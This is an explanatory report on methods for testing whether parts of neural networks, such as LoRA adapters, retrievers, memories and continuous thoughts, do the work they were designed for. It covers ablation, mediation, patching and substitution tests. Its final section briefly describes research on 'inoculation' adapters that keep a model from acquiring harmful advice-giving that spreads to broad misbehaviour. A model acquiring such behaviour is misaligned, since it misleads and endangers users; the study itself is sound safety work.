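# How to tell whether a part of a neural network does the work it was designed for

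## What it means for a component to be used

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts from mostly random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. People choose the architecture, which covers how many layers the network has, what feeds into what, and which special parts sit beside the ordinary layers. They usually add a special part for a stated purpose, such as a memory meant to let the model recall the past. This report calls such a part a component, and the job its designers say it does in the working system its designed function.

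The architecture limits what a component can receive and where its output can go. Within those limits, training determines what the component sends and whether later parts of the network depend on it. A trained network may therefore use a component in a way its designers didn't intend, or not use it, and the network's accuracy will often look the same either way.

### Components and their designed functions

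An adapter specialises a large, trained model for a new task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced a design that freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, A and B, so that a layer with input x computes W₀x + BAx. The product BA has low rank, so it can alter the layer's output along only a few directions; one or two can be enough where the full matrix has 12,288. B starts at zero, so a new LoRA adapter has no effect on the output, and any skill it ends up with has to come from the training data.

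A memory stores information from earlier in a video, a conversation or a task and returns some of it when the current input is not enough. A retriever searches an outside collection, usually of documents, and adds what it finds to the model's input, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its parametric memory, the information stored in its weights.

Some components exist to give a model more computation before it answers. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps, and each word becomes input for the next. A continuous thought replaces the written word with a hidden state, one of the model's internal vectors, which the model takes directly as its next input. Designers hope this will use less computation than long written reasoning and escape the limits of words (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*,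 2026). A loop applies the same block of layers several times, so that the model can work longer on a problem without writing anything. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model with eight distinct layers and repeated the middle four. With 32 passes through that block, called a recurrence depth of 32, the model is effectively 132 layers deep.

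Finally, some networks consist of separate modules connected by a channel. The channel is designed to carry a message that the receiving module combines with its own knowledge. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, take this requirement from Global Workspace Theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it.

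### Why training need not respect a design

The loss depends only on how the network's outputs compare with the right answers. Two networks that give the same outputs therefore have the same loss, even if one relies on a component and the other ignores it.

A little algebra makes this concrete. Suppose a designer splits a model into a router, which picks a hidden variable z on the basis of the input x, and a generator, which produces the answer y from x and z together. Summing over the values of z, the whole model computes

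p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Training fits p(y | x), which is the sum over z of the router's p(z | x) times the generator's p(y | x, z). If the generator learns to ignore z, so that p(y | x, z) is the same for every z, the sum still comes out right whatever probabilities the router assigns. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when the router and generator are both full language models, many ways of dividing the work between them fit the data equally well.

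Which of these solutions a network learns depends a good deal on which is easiest to learn. In an experiment in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network learned to classify handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with their class. It picked up the colour almost at once and the digit itself only later. An entire input can go unused for the same reason. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) deals with robot controllers that take instructions in language. If each instruction comes with its own irrelevant visual cue during training, the controller can learn to act on the cue and ignore the instruction. The fault stays hidden until someone pairs one task's instruction with another task's cue.

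### Posterior collapse, an early case

Researchers met the problem in a clean form about a decade ago. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, started from the standard language model of the time, which predicted each word of a sentence from the words before it. They added an encoder that compresses the whole sentence into a vector z, and a decoder that writes the sentence out again with z as an extra input. The designed function of z was to hold properties of the sentence as a whole, such as its topic and style. A model of this type, a variational autoencoder, learns by maximising

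E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the sentence and the expectation runs over values of z that the encoder proposes. The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing x. The second is a charge. It measures how far q(z | x), the encoder's distribution over z for this particular sentence, departs from the prior p(z), which is the same for every sentence. An encoder that outputs the prior every time pays nothing, and its z carries no information.

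Nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' straightforward training runs ended with the KL term at zero and the decoder behaving as a plain language model. During training, the decoder receives the true preceding words, which already predict the next word fairly well, while z is noisy. So the decoder learned to rely on the words. After that, almost no training signal reached the encoder, and the model stayed in this state. This outcome is called posterior collapse.

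Bowman and colleagues combined two remedies. They gradually raised the penalty for storing information in z, starting from zero, and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. On a standard corpus, this got a little information into z. The penalty was 2 out of a total loss of 101, compared with 100 for the plain language model, where lower is better. When they hid all the preceding words, the penalty rose to 15 and the autoencoder clearly beat a language model that also couldn't see those words, 125 to 135. The latent variable could therefore do its job, but it did much of it only when the decoder couldn't use the preceding words.

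One might blame clumsy optimisation. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, showed that a perfect optimiser would usually drop z as well. They treat the training objective as the length of a message that describes x by sending z first and the remaining detail afterwards. The average length is at least

H(data) + E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))]

H(data) is the entropy of the data, the shortest average length any code can reach. The other term is the extra code length caused by the mismatch between the encoder's approximation of the posterior over z and the true posterior p(z | x). With practical encoders, this never reaches zero while z is in use. A decoder strong enough to model the data alone can avoid the extra length by not using z, because the true posterior then equals the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. As a result, z encodes only what the decoder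 can't model by itself.

This strict argument applies only when using the component is explicitly penalized, which is not the case for an adapter or a loop. The weaker version is that learning an easier solution first removes the pressure to learn another, and this applies much more widely.

Demisse (2026) reports in *λ-VAE* that collapse still occurs "to varying degrees in most practical VAE training runs". The paper compares two image models that have nearly identical scores, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but differ more than sixfold in how much of the decoder's capacity serves the latent code. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) presents a model that fills gaps in recordings of nerve cells. Its latent variable collapsed despite the usual countermeasures, apparently because other connections already supplied most of what the model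 could know about the gap. Stronger pressure to use the latent variable would have made it more active without establishing that the activity carried anything useful.

### Five claims behind one word

"The model uses its memory" can mean at least five things:

- Presence: the relevant information is in the component.
- Need: the trained model performs worse without the component.
- Content: what the component carries affects the output.
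- Mechanism: it does so by the designed computation.
- Credit: the component is the reason the new architecture beats the old one.

People often offer evidence for one of these as though it settled another, so it is worth seeing how they come apart.

Researchers usually test whether a model contains some information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the model's internal state. A successful probe may have found information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to close nested brackets correctly. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read off how deeply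 the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, yet deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, the one from a closing bracket to its partner, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Although the model did not need the depth directions, it may still have used them, since further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that such directions help determine where the attention link should point.

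*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the information available to a model is used in its answer. If V is the correct value, H the model's internal state just before it answers and Y the answer, then the available information is the mutual information I(V; H) and the used information is I(V; Y). The ratio of used to available information lies between 0 and 1. This measure works because everything in the answer has to pass through H. But information about V can reach the answer without passing through a particular component, and in that case the ratio doesn't show what the component did.

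A model can depend on a component while making almost no use of the specific information in it. In *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) attached a memory to a model that predicts video. On one dataset, the memory improved predictions, and the improvement disappeared when they replaced the memory with zeros or random numbers. Replacing it with an average of memories from the training videos preserved nearly all of the improvement, even though the average contained no information about the video being predicted.

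The content of a message between modules can also matter when the network performs the wrong computation. He and Wu describe a network in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the question is where the football is, the first module should send the holder's name, and the second should look up that person's location. If the first module also has access to the locations, it could instead send the finished answer for the second to repeat. In both networks, cutting the channel ruins the answer and swapping the message changes it. He and Wu trained two models that differ only in their training data. One relayed finished answers, while the other combined the message with the second module's own information.

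The last sense, credit, is a claim about two architectures rather than one trained model. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) gave each module of a network a phase, a direction that rotates over time, and let two modules communicate more strongly the closer their phases align. On the hardest setting of a test with unfamiliar pairs of objects, this network beat the next best model by 5.1 percentage points. Freezing the phases after training reduced its performance to chance, so the trained network depended on evolving phases to route its messages. But networks trained from scratch to route messages by content reached 70.2% and 72.5%, against 72.9% for the original, a difference within the noise of five training runs. The advantage over other models therefore seems to come from the division into modules, which both versions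 share.

Some of the five claims can be true of a component even when earlier ones are false. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes recover little about the count from some internal states, although replacing those states changes the model's answer. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A component's content can also affect the answer when the network doesn't need that component. When He and Wu gave their network a second route between modules, switching off the main channel hardly hurt performance, but transplanting a message into that channel still changed the answer. Backup behaviour, in which other parts take over from a missing one, can make a working component look unused. The main families of test, which are ablation, causal mediation and content substitution, can therefore give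 conflicting results for the same model.

### Vestigial, repurposed, working as designed

A component is vestigial if its content makes little or no difference to what the trained model does, as with the latent variable after posterior collapse. A component is repurposed if it helps, but by some means other than its designed function. Examples are the video memory that works as well with an average in it, and a channel that relays finished answers when its designers wanted the receiver to do some of the work. A component works as designed if its content shapes the output through the computation its designers describe. These terms don't settle how much credit a component deserves. The phases in the modular network do their job, for example, but another mechanism does it about as well.

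Use comes in degrees and changes with the task. On a different dataset, the video memory just described kept about 70% of its benefit when Tiwari and colleagues filled it with content unrelated to the video, so some of the gain seemed to depend on the right memory. Aswal and colleagues removed the continuous thoughts from Coconut, a method that trains language models to reason in hidden states. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task of following links through a graph, and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. They trained a separate model for each task, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast. Even on the graph task, strongly amplifying certain directions within the thoughts changed the model's answers, so the thoughts were not completely inert. "Vestigial" therefore describes a particular trained model on a particular task, and may not apply to the same design elsewhere.

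## How ablation, mediation and substitution tests work

To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers change the network or its input and run the network again. Ablation removes the component. Causal mediation changes the input and measures how much of the resulting change in the output passes through the component. Content substitution leaves the component running but changes the information it carries. An invented example shows why these tests can give different results.

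### Two networks with the same score

Networks A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each has a retriever that adds a passage of text to every question. Each network's weights hold the answers to 60 of them. The passages contain the right answers to those 60 questions and to 30 others. The remaining 10 answers are in neither the weights nor the passages.

Network A answers from its weights when it can and copies from the retrieved passage when it can't. Network B copies whenever the passage contains an answer and otherwise answers from its weights. Both get 90 questions right with retrieval and 60 without it.

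A and B behave differently once the passages change. Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive and someone updates the passage about the company. B gives the new name, but A keeps giving the old one if that name is stored in its weights. If the designers added the retriever to keep answers current, it does that job in B but mostly fails to in A.

### Ablation

In test-time ablation, the experimenter runs the trained network on a set of inputs, then replaces the component's output with something uninformative and runs the same inputs again, without changing the weights. For a retriever, the replacement can be an empty passage. A and B both drop from 90 to 60, so each needs the passages for 30 answers. The test can't show where the other 60 answers come from when the passages are present.

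Most components output vectors, and no vector is an obvious equivalent of a blank page. Researchers mainly use three replacements:

- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced for some other input, usually repeating this with many inputs and averaging the results.

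Zeros are the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect them to be neutral for a network. Zeros may never have occurred in training, and the network may break for that reason alone. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to play chess using continuous thoughts. Before a final stage of reinforcement learning, 48% of its moves were legal. Replacing the thoughts with one fixed vector, or with random noise of the same magnitude, made no detectable difference, and removing them did mild damage. Replacing them with exact zeros left only 1% of moves legal. The zero test alone would have suggested that the model relied heavily on the content of its thoughts.

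Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its normal operating conditions, but they delete less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they remove only the information that varies across the reference set. If every input in the set is an English question about a city, the replacement still carries "English" and "city". This helps isolate one fact, but it would hide a component whose job was to signal the language. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), mean ablation inserts one average vector, while resample ablation inserts real outputs and averages their effects. In a nonlinear network, the two methods can give different results.

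A matched control helps to interpret the damage caused by an ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a disturbance of the same size at the same place as its control. If the control does as much damage as the ablation, the damage is poor evidence of what the component contributes.

Resampling would distinguish A from B, which blank passages don't. If each of the 90 useful passages is replaced with one that answers a different question, A still gets 60 right, while B copies 90 wrong answers and gets none right. But the score alone doesn't prove that B copied, since irrelevant text might have confused it. One has to check whether its wrong answers match those in the passages.

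### Training without the component

Test-time ablation measures how much worse a trained network does when a component is removed. That can differ from the benefit of including the component in the design, because a network trained without it might have learned to compensate. Suppose a third network, trained with no retriever, stores 75 of the 100 answers in its weights. The retriever then adds 15 correct answers to what the simpler design can do, although removing it from A or B reduces the number of correct answers by 30.

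Tian (2026) notes in *Beyond receptive fields* that both procedures are called "ablation". Interpretability researchers usually mean removing a component from a trained network, while tables in papers that propose an architecture usually report the results of retraining without it. Tian compared the two on networks that label each position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of genome. The component was a set of blocks meant to let the network use information from distant positions. These blocks also contained normalization layers, which rescale their input using its mean and spread over the whole sequence and so pass on a rough summary of it.

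Deleting the blocks from a trained network also deleted their normalization layers, which removed part of that summary. Networks trained from scratch without the blocks still got the summary through their remaining normalization layers. On simulated genomes, the blocks' contribution was therefore 8.3 times higher when measured by ablation than by retraining, and on real human genomes it was 16.1 times higher. When Tian computed the normalization separately at each position, the two measurements nearly agreed.

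Retraining is therefore the better test of whether a component deserves credit for an architecture's performance, while removal better shows what the existing model depends on, provided it cuts only what the experimenter intends. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses removal to find which parts of small language models are risky to remove, and notes that anyone who prunes parts would need to train the model further.

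### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis comes from causal statistics. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so the drug acts both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, with the model's input in place of the drug and an internal component in place of the aspirin.

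Let x₀ be the original input and x₁ a changed one. Z(x) is what the component carries when the input is x, and Y(x, z) is the outcome when the input is x and the component carries z. With E for the average over many inputs, Pearl's definitions become:

Total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

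To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the input but holds the component at its old content. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the input the same but gives the component the content it would have had under the new input. These effects are hard to estimate in medicine because a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues point out that networks don't have this problem, because an experimenter can run the same input under any intervention.

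To apply this to A and B, we pair each question with another of the same kind, meaning that the weights hold both answers or neither, and the passages contain both answers or neither. The original question is x₀, its partner is x₁, and the passage is Z. The outcome Y is 1 if the network gives the partner's right answer and 0 otherwise. The two answers always differ, so Y starts at 0 for every pair. We also assume that A and B will copy an answer from a passage about something else.

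- Change the question and the passage together. Both networks now give the partner's right answer in 90 cases, so the total effect is 90.
- Change only the question. A finds the new answer in its weights 60 times and copies an outdated one 30 times, so its direct effect is 60. B copies the outdated answer every time, so its direct effect is 0.
- Change only the passage. A ignores it for the 60 questions it can already answer and copies it for the other 30, so its indirect effect is 30. B copies it all 90 times, so its indirect effect is 90.

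A third of the total effect goes through A's passages and all of it goes through B's, so mediation shows a difference between A and B that the test with blank passages did not.

Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2, an early language model, continued with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1, about 94 times as high. To measure how much of this change passes through a single neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man".

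### Activation patching

Activation patching, the usual way to measure an indirect effect, copies an internal value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the model's preference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation helps to carry information about the landmark. The experimenter then repeats this for every other part of interest.

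The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish the two people. It won't find the parts that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose the model answers one prompt correctly and the other prompt is a corrupted version of it. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the correct one shows whether that activation is necessary, and copying in the other direction shows whether it is enough to restore the right answer. If an answer needs two parts working together, corrupting either one will spoil it, but repairing just one in a corrupted run won't restore it. If either part is enough on its own, repairing one will restore the answer, but corrupting one does no visible harm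 because the other still works. This is how backup behaviour can hide a working component.

A patch that changes the answer doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched part either. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of altering the one that usually carries the information.

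### Why direct and indirect effects may not add up

For A and B, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total of 90. Pearl shows that this always happens in linear systems, but the general rule is

TE(x₀ → x₁) = NIE(x₀ → x₁) − NDE(x₁ → x₀)

The last term is the direct effect of changing the input back. In a linear system, it is equal and opposite to the direct effect of the original change, so subtracting it is the same as adding that effect. Neural networks aren't linear, so their direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The treatment cures the patient, yet the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because neither the drug nor the aspirin does anything alone.

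Something similar happens with network C, a question-answering network that checks whether the passage is about the question. If it is, C copies the answer from the passage. Otherwise, C answers from its weights. It also scores 90 with retrieval and 60 without. Changing the question and passage together again has an effect of 90. Changing only the question creates a mismatch, so C answers from its weights and produces 60 of the new answers. Changing only the passage also creates a mismatch, so C doesn't use the passage. The direct effect is therefore 60 and the indirect effect is 0. Their sum is 30 less than the total effect because 30 of the new answers require both the new question and the new passage.

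Researchers define the indirect effect in different ways. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) starts from the changed input and measures the effect of restoring the component's old content. For C, this gives 90 − 60 = 30 instead of 0. Both numbers are correct, but they can lead to very different conclusions about how much C relies on retrieval.

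In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads, the units that move information between words, added up to roughly the total effect. The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects was also within 12% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. In the largest version of the model, however, the single-neuron effects summed to 2.9, while changing the neurons together had an effect of 225.2, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed almost all of the effect.

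### Content substitution and interchange interventions

The simplest content substitution for a retriever is to edit the text, replacing the right answer in each of the 90 useful passages with a false one of the same type and leaving the rest unchanged. After this edit, A changes 30 of its answers and B changes all 90.

C also changes 90, so it was copying from the passages even though its indirect effect was zero. Swapping whole passages had changed their subject, which made C stop copying, whereas the false values left the subject intact. A substitution should therefore change as little as possible besides the content under test. Tiwari and colleagues follow this rule with video memories. They replace only the value that the model reads at one step and keep the query, the number of memory entries and all earlier computation the same. This requires access to the point where the model reads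 its memory, but no retraining. It measures only the effect of that one read, not the effect of changing earlier ones.

Content specificity is the share of a component's benefit that depends on the right content, which differs from the number of changed answers. False passages bring A back to 60 correct answers, so its entire benefit of 30 correct answers depends on correct passages, even though most of them do not affect its answers.

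When a component carries a vector, the experimenter can't simply write a false value into it, so they take one from a run on another input, the donor. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this an interchange intervention and explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the content of L into the first run, and lets that run finish. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

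Interchange interventions use activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction with only an input, a mediator and an output. Interchange interventions are a more demanding test than ablation because the hypothesis has to predict the network's exact answer. Many faults could lower a network's accuracy, but few would make it give the predicted answer.

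Geiger and colleagues then applied the test to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 88% of hard examples, and they wanted to know whether it worked out the relations between phrases in reaching its answer. They found locations that behaved as the hypothesis predicted, but only on part of the data. They counted a result only if it included pairs for which the hypothesis predicted a changed answer. Otherwise, a location that the network ignores could pass the test whenever the predicted answer stays the same.

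### Choosing a donor

A good donor makes rival hypotheses predict different outputs. In the adding network, L might hold x + y, it might hold the finished total, which later layers repeat, or the network might ignore L. With 4, 5 and 6 as the donor, these three hypotheses predict 12, 15 and 6, respectively. With 4, 5 and 3, the first two both predict 12, so the experiment can't distinguish them, even if repeated. He and Wu choose their donors this way to tell whether a module relays an answer or computes one.

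*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows why adding ordinary test data can't replace such a choice. The researchers trained networks on images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour matched the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same sort. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time. Colour and shape always agreed in the unedited images, so no number of them could have exposed the difference.

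Their remedy is to list the hypotheses that fit the data, pick an edit on which at least two of them disagree, discard those that turn out wrong, and repeat until the remaining hypotheses agree on every permitted edit. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. If the true mechanism is on the list, the remaining hypotheses are guaranteed to predict the result of every permitted edit correctly. The guarantee fails if the true mechanism is missing, and the procedure may not reveal that it is. When a network bypassed a unit that every hypothesis relied on, the guarantees about that unit could be false. Twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so it is worth running some tests that were not chosen to distinguish between the listed hypotheses.

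### Why probes and attention maps are not tests of use

A probe doesn't change the network's internal state, so it can't show what would happen to the output if that state were different. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, a second computes i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit never changes the output. In BERT, their probes detected the relation between two noun phrases almost everywhere they looked, but their interventions found only a few places where it affected the answer.

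The same could happen with Network A. If it encodes each passage before the step that determines whether it copies the answer, a probe could recover the passage's answer for all 90 questions, including the 60 where the network doesn't use that answer.

An attention map shows how strongly a head weights each word. The head's output is Σ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight on word j and vⱼ is a vector computed from the model's state at that word. The map shows α but not v. A head can put most of its weight on a passage even if v contains nothing about the answer or later layers don't use the head's output. The model may also use information from a word with a small weight, because earlier layers may already have copied that information to another word. Vig and colleagues note that heavy attention to a sentence's first word may be "null attention".

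Researchers studying gender bias in GPT-2 changed the attention weights and measured the effect. Most heads contributed little to the bias, and many reduced it. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing them all. The attention maps of the three most influential heads lined up with relevant words, so such maps can suggest where to intervene.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places these kinds of evidence on Pearl's "causal ladder". Probes establish associations. Ablation and patching establish the average effect of an intervention on the prompts tested. They don't show that the part is the only mechanism or that it will work the same way on new prompts. The top rung covers claims about how the model would have answered a particular prompt if one thing had been different. Joshi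 and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strict when the thing changed is a retrieved passage, because anyone can read the edit and rerun the model. It is a serious problem for internal vectors, because an experimenter who changes one may not know what else it represented.

### Comparing the methods

Researchers often choose a test based on how much computation it needs. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, although *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution patching, an approximation that needs less computation. The number of possible interchange interventions grows quickly because every input can serve as a donor for every other. Geiger and colleagues' 1,000 examples made a million ordered pairs, and their 154 experiments took an average of 1.15 hours each. Editing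 passages needs much less computation and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or attention map | Information is present, or a head gives weight to a word | Whether the output depends on it | Internal states; an ordinary run, plus training a small classifier for a probe |
| Test-time ablation | How much the trained network loses under a given replacement | Whether the specific content mattered, and whether other parts took over | Control of the component's output; one more run per input and replacement |
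| Training without the component | How much the design gains over one that lacks the component | How the original network uses the component | Training code and data; at least one full training run |
| Causal mediation | How much of the effect of a chosen input change passes through the component | What computation the component takes part in, and how it behaves under other changes | Ability to save and overwrite what the component carries; one more run per component and input pair |
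| Content substitution, including interchange interventions | Whether the output follows the content and, with a suitable donor, which rival hypothesis fits | Hypotheses that nobody listed, and whether the network could do without the component | Control of the passage or internal vector; one more run per substitution, no retraining |

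## Adapters that change nothing, or help for another reason

A LoRA adapter is easy to experiment on because it is a separate file of numbers. Researchers can switch it off, swap it for another or delete part of it without changing the rest of the model.

Besides the frozen weight matrix W and the trained product BA, the usual LoRA formula has a fixed factor α/r, where r is the adapter's rank. The factor sets the strength of the update, so a layer with input x computes

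Wx + (α/r)BAx

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so a new adapter leaves the layer's output at exactly Wx. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for B is (α/r)g(Ax)ᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)Bᵀgxᵀ. Only the gradient for A is zero at the start, because it contains B. The first step therefore changes B, and A starts to change afterwards. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. If training barely changes B, the adapter file has the right format and loads without an error but does almost nothing.

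### A public adapter with no effect

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found such a file on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They were studying how much of its existing ability a model loses in merging, which adds the updates of several adapters to the same weights in the hope that the model gains all their skills. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model and ran two checks on each candidate adapter.

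They first checked that the adapter's configuration file named exactly this base model. Then they computed the total size of the update and required it to exceed 1.0:

√(Σ ‖(α/r)BA‖²) > 1.0

The sum runs over all adapted layers, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. They measured the product BA because only BA affects the output, and many different pairs of A and B give the same product.

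One adapter, listed as a coding specialist, had a norm of 0.02, while the four adapters that passed had norms from 1.07 to 16.6. With the coding adapter attached, every forward pass matched the base model's to within floating-point rounding error. On all ten short prompts, the most likely next token was the same with and without the adapter.

A merging experiment that includes this empty adapter combines one fewer working adapter than it reports. A method that seems to combine four skills safely has combined only three, which is easier. Adding the empty adapter barely changes the scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model scored 70.7%, a plain merge of the four sound adapters scored 61.5%, and the same merge with the empty adapter added scored 61.2%.

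Another candidate did far more damage, cutting the score to 38.1% when added to the four sound adapters. Its page listed it for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of defect inflated the apparent harm from merging, but in this experiment nearly all of the inflation came from the adapter for the wrong model. Only the configuration check caught this adapter, because the comparison on short prompts, which had exposed the empty adapter at once, showed nothing odd about it.

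Aharon and colleagues also sampled 80 adapters from search results for two base models. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had a near-zero norm. Six of the 80 passed the audit. Many of the mismatched adapters may work on the model they were made for, so the pass rate doesn't measure how many public adapters are broken. The near-zero adapters would probably do little on any model, and ten of the 11 came from the search for Llama 3.1.

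### Which part of an adapter does the work

Even a useful adapter may contain parts the model doesn't need. In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) worked with an older design that inserts small trainable modules into every layer. Versions trained without adapters in the first five layers kept 97.1% of the original performance across eight language tasks. A single model trained to cope with varying numbers of missing adapters kept 95.4%. When they combined eight adapters for one task, the two most active did about as well as all eight. The exception was CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. There, removing the combined adapters from just the first layer made the model worse than one with an ordinary single adapter.

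A more recent experiment divides the adapter's output instead of its layers. Write ΔW for the whole update (α/r)BA, z(x) for what the layer receives on input x, and μ for the average of z over many inputs. The vector that the adapter adds is then

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The term ΔW μ is the same for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks for 18 language models, then ran them with one term at a time. The adapters kept 85% of their accuracy gain with only the constant term, and 61% with only the term that varies with the input. These add up to well over 100%, so each term can replace much of what the other does.

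Gröger and colleagues then trained a constant vector for each layer from scratch, without LoRA. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% with no adapter. On one model with 1.5 billion weights, this required training about 40,000 numbers instead of 9.2 million. They argue that the base model already has the skill, and the adapter pushes it into a state where it uses that skill. If they are right, an adapter designed to carry the skill would be a repurposed component.

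The success of a constant vector doesn't prove that it switches on an ability the model already had, because such a vector can also store new information. Gröger and colleagues trained some on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which no base model could have known in advance, and the vectors did as well as LoRA there too. Early versions of OLMo-2-7B provide better evidence. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a constant vector worked for seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the constant vector worked for 38 to 41. This is what one would expect if the vector mostly switches on abilities the model has already learned in pretraining.

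### Random and irrelevant adapters

One can test whether an adapter works because of what it was trained on by replacing it with one trained on something else. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for an adapter meant to keep a model from learning a bad trait. Their training data combined a desirable trait with an undesirable one. In one case, the answers were in French but gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and training on such advice tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects too. They first trained an "inoculation" adapter on the bad trait alone. They then froze it, kept it attached while a second adapter learned from the mixed data, and discarded it. Because the model already had the bad trait during training, the second adapter was under less pressure to learn it, though whether the trait is really gone afterwards is a separate question.

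Perhaps any frozen adapter would have helped, simply by disturbing the training. Riché and colleagues tried two replacements across nine such setups:

- A random adapter, scaled to the same norm, did about as well as no inoculation in every setup.
- An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait, such as writing in capitals, suppressed the bad trait somewhat in several setups, but significantly less than the real one.

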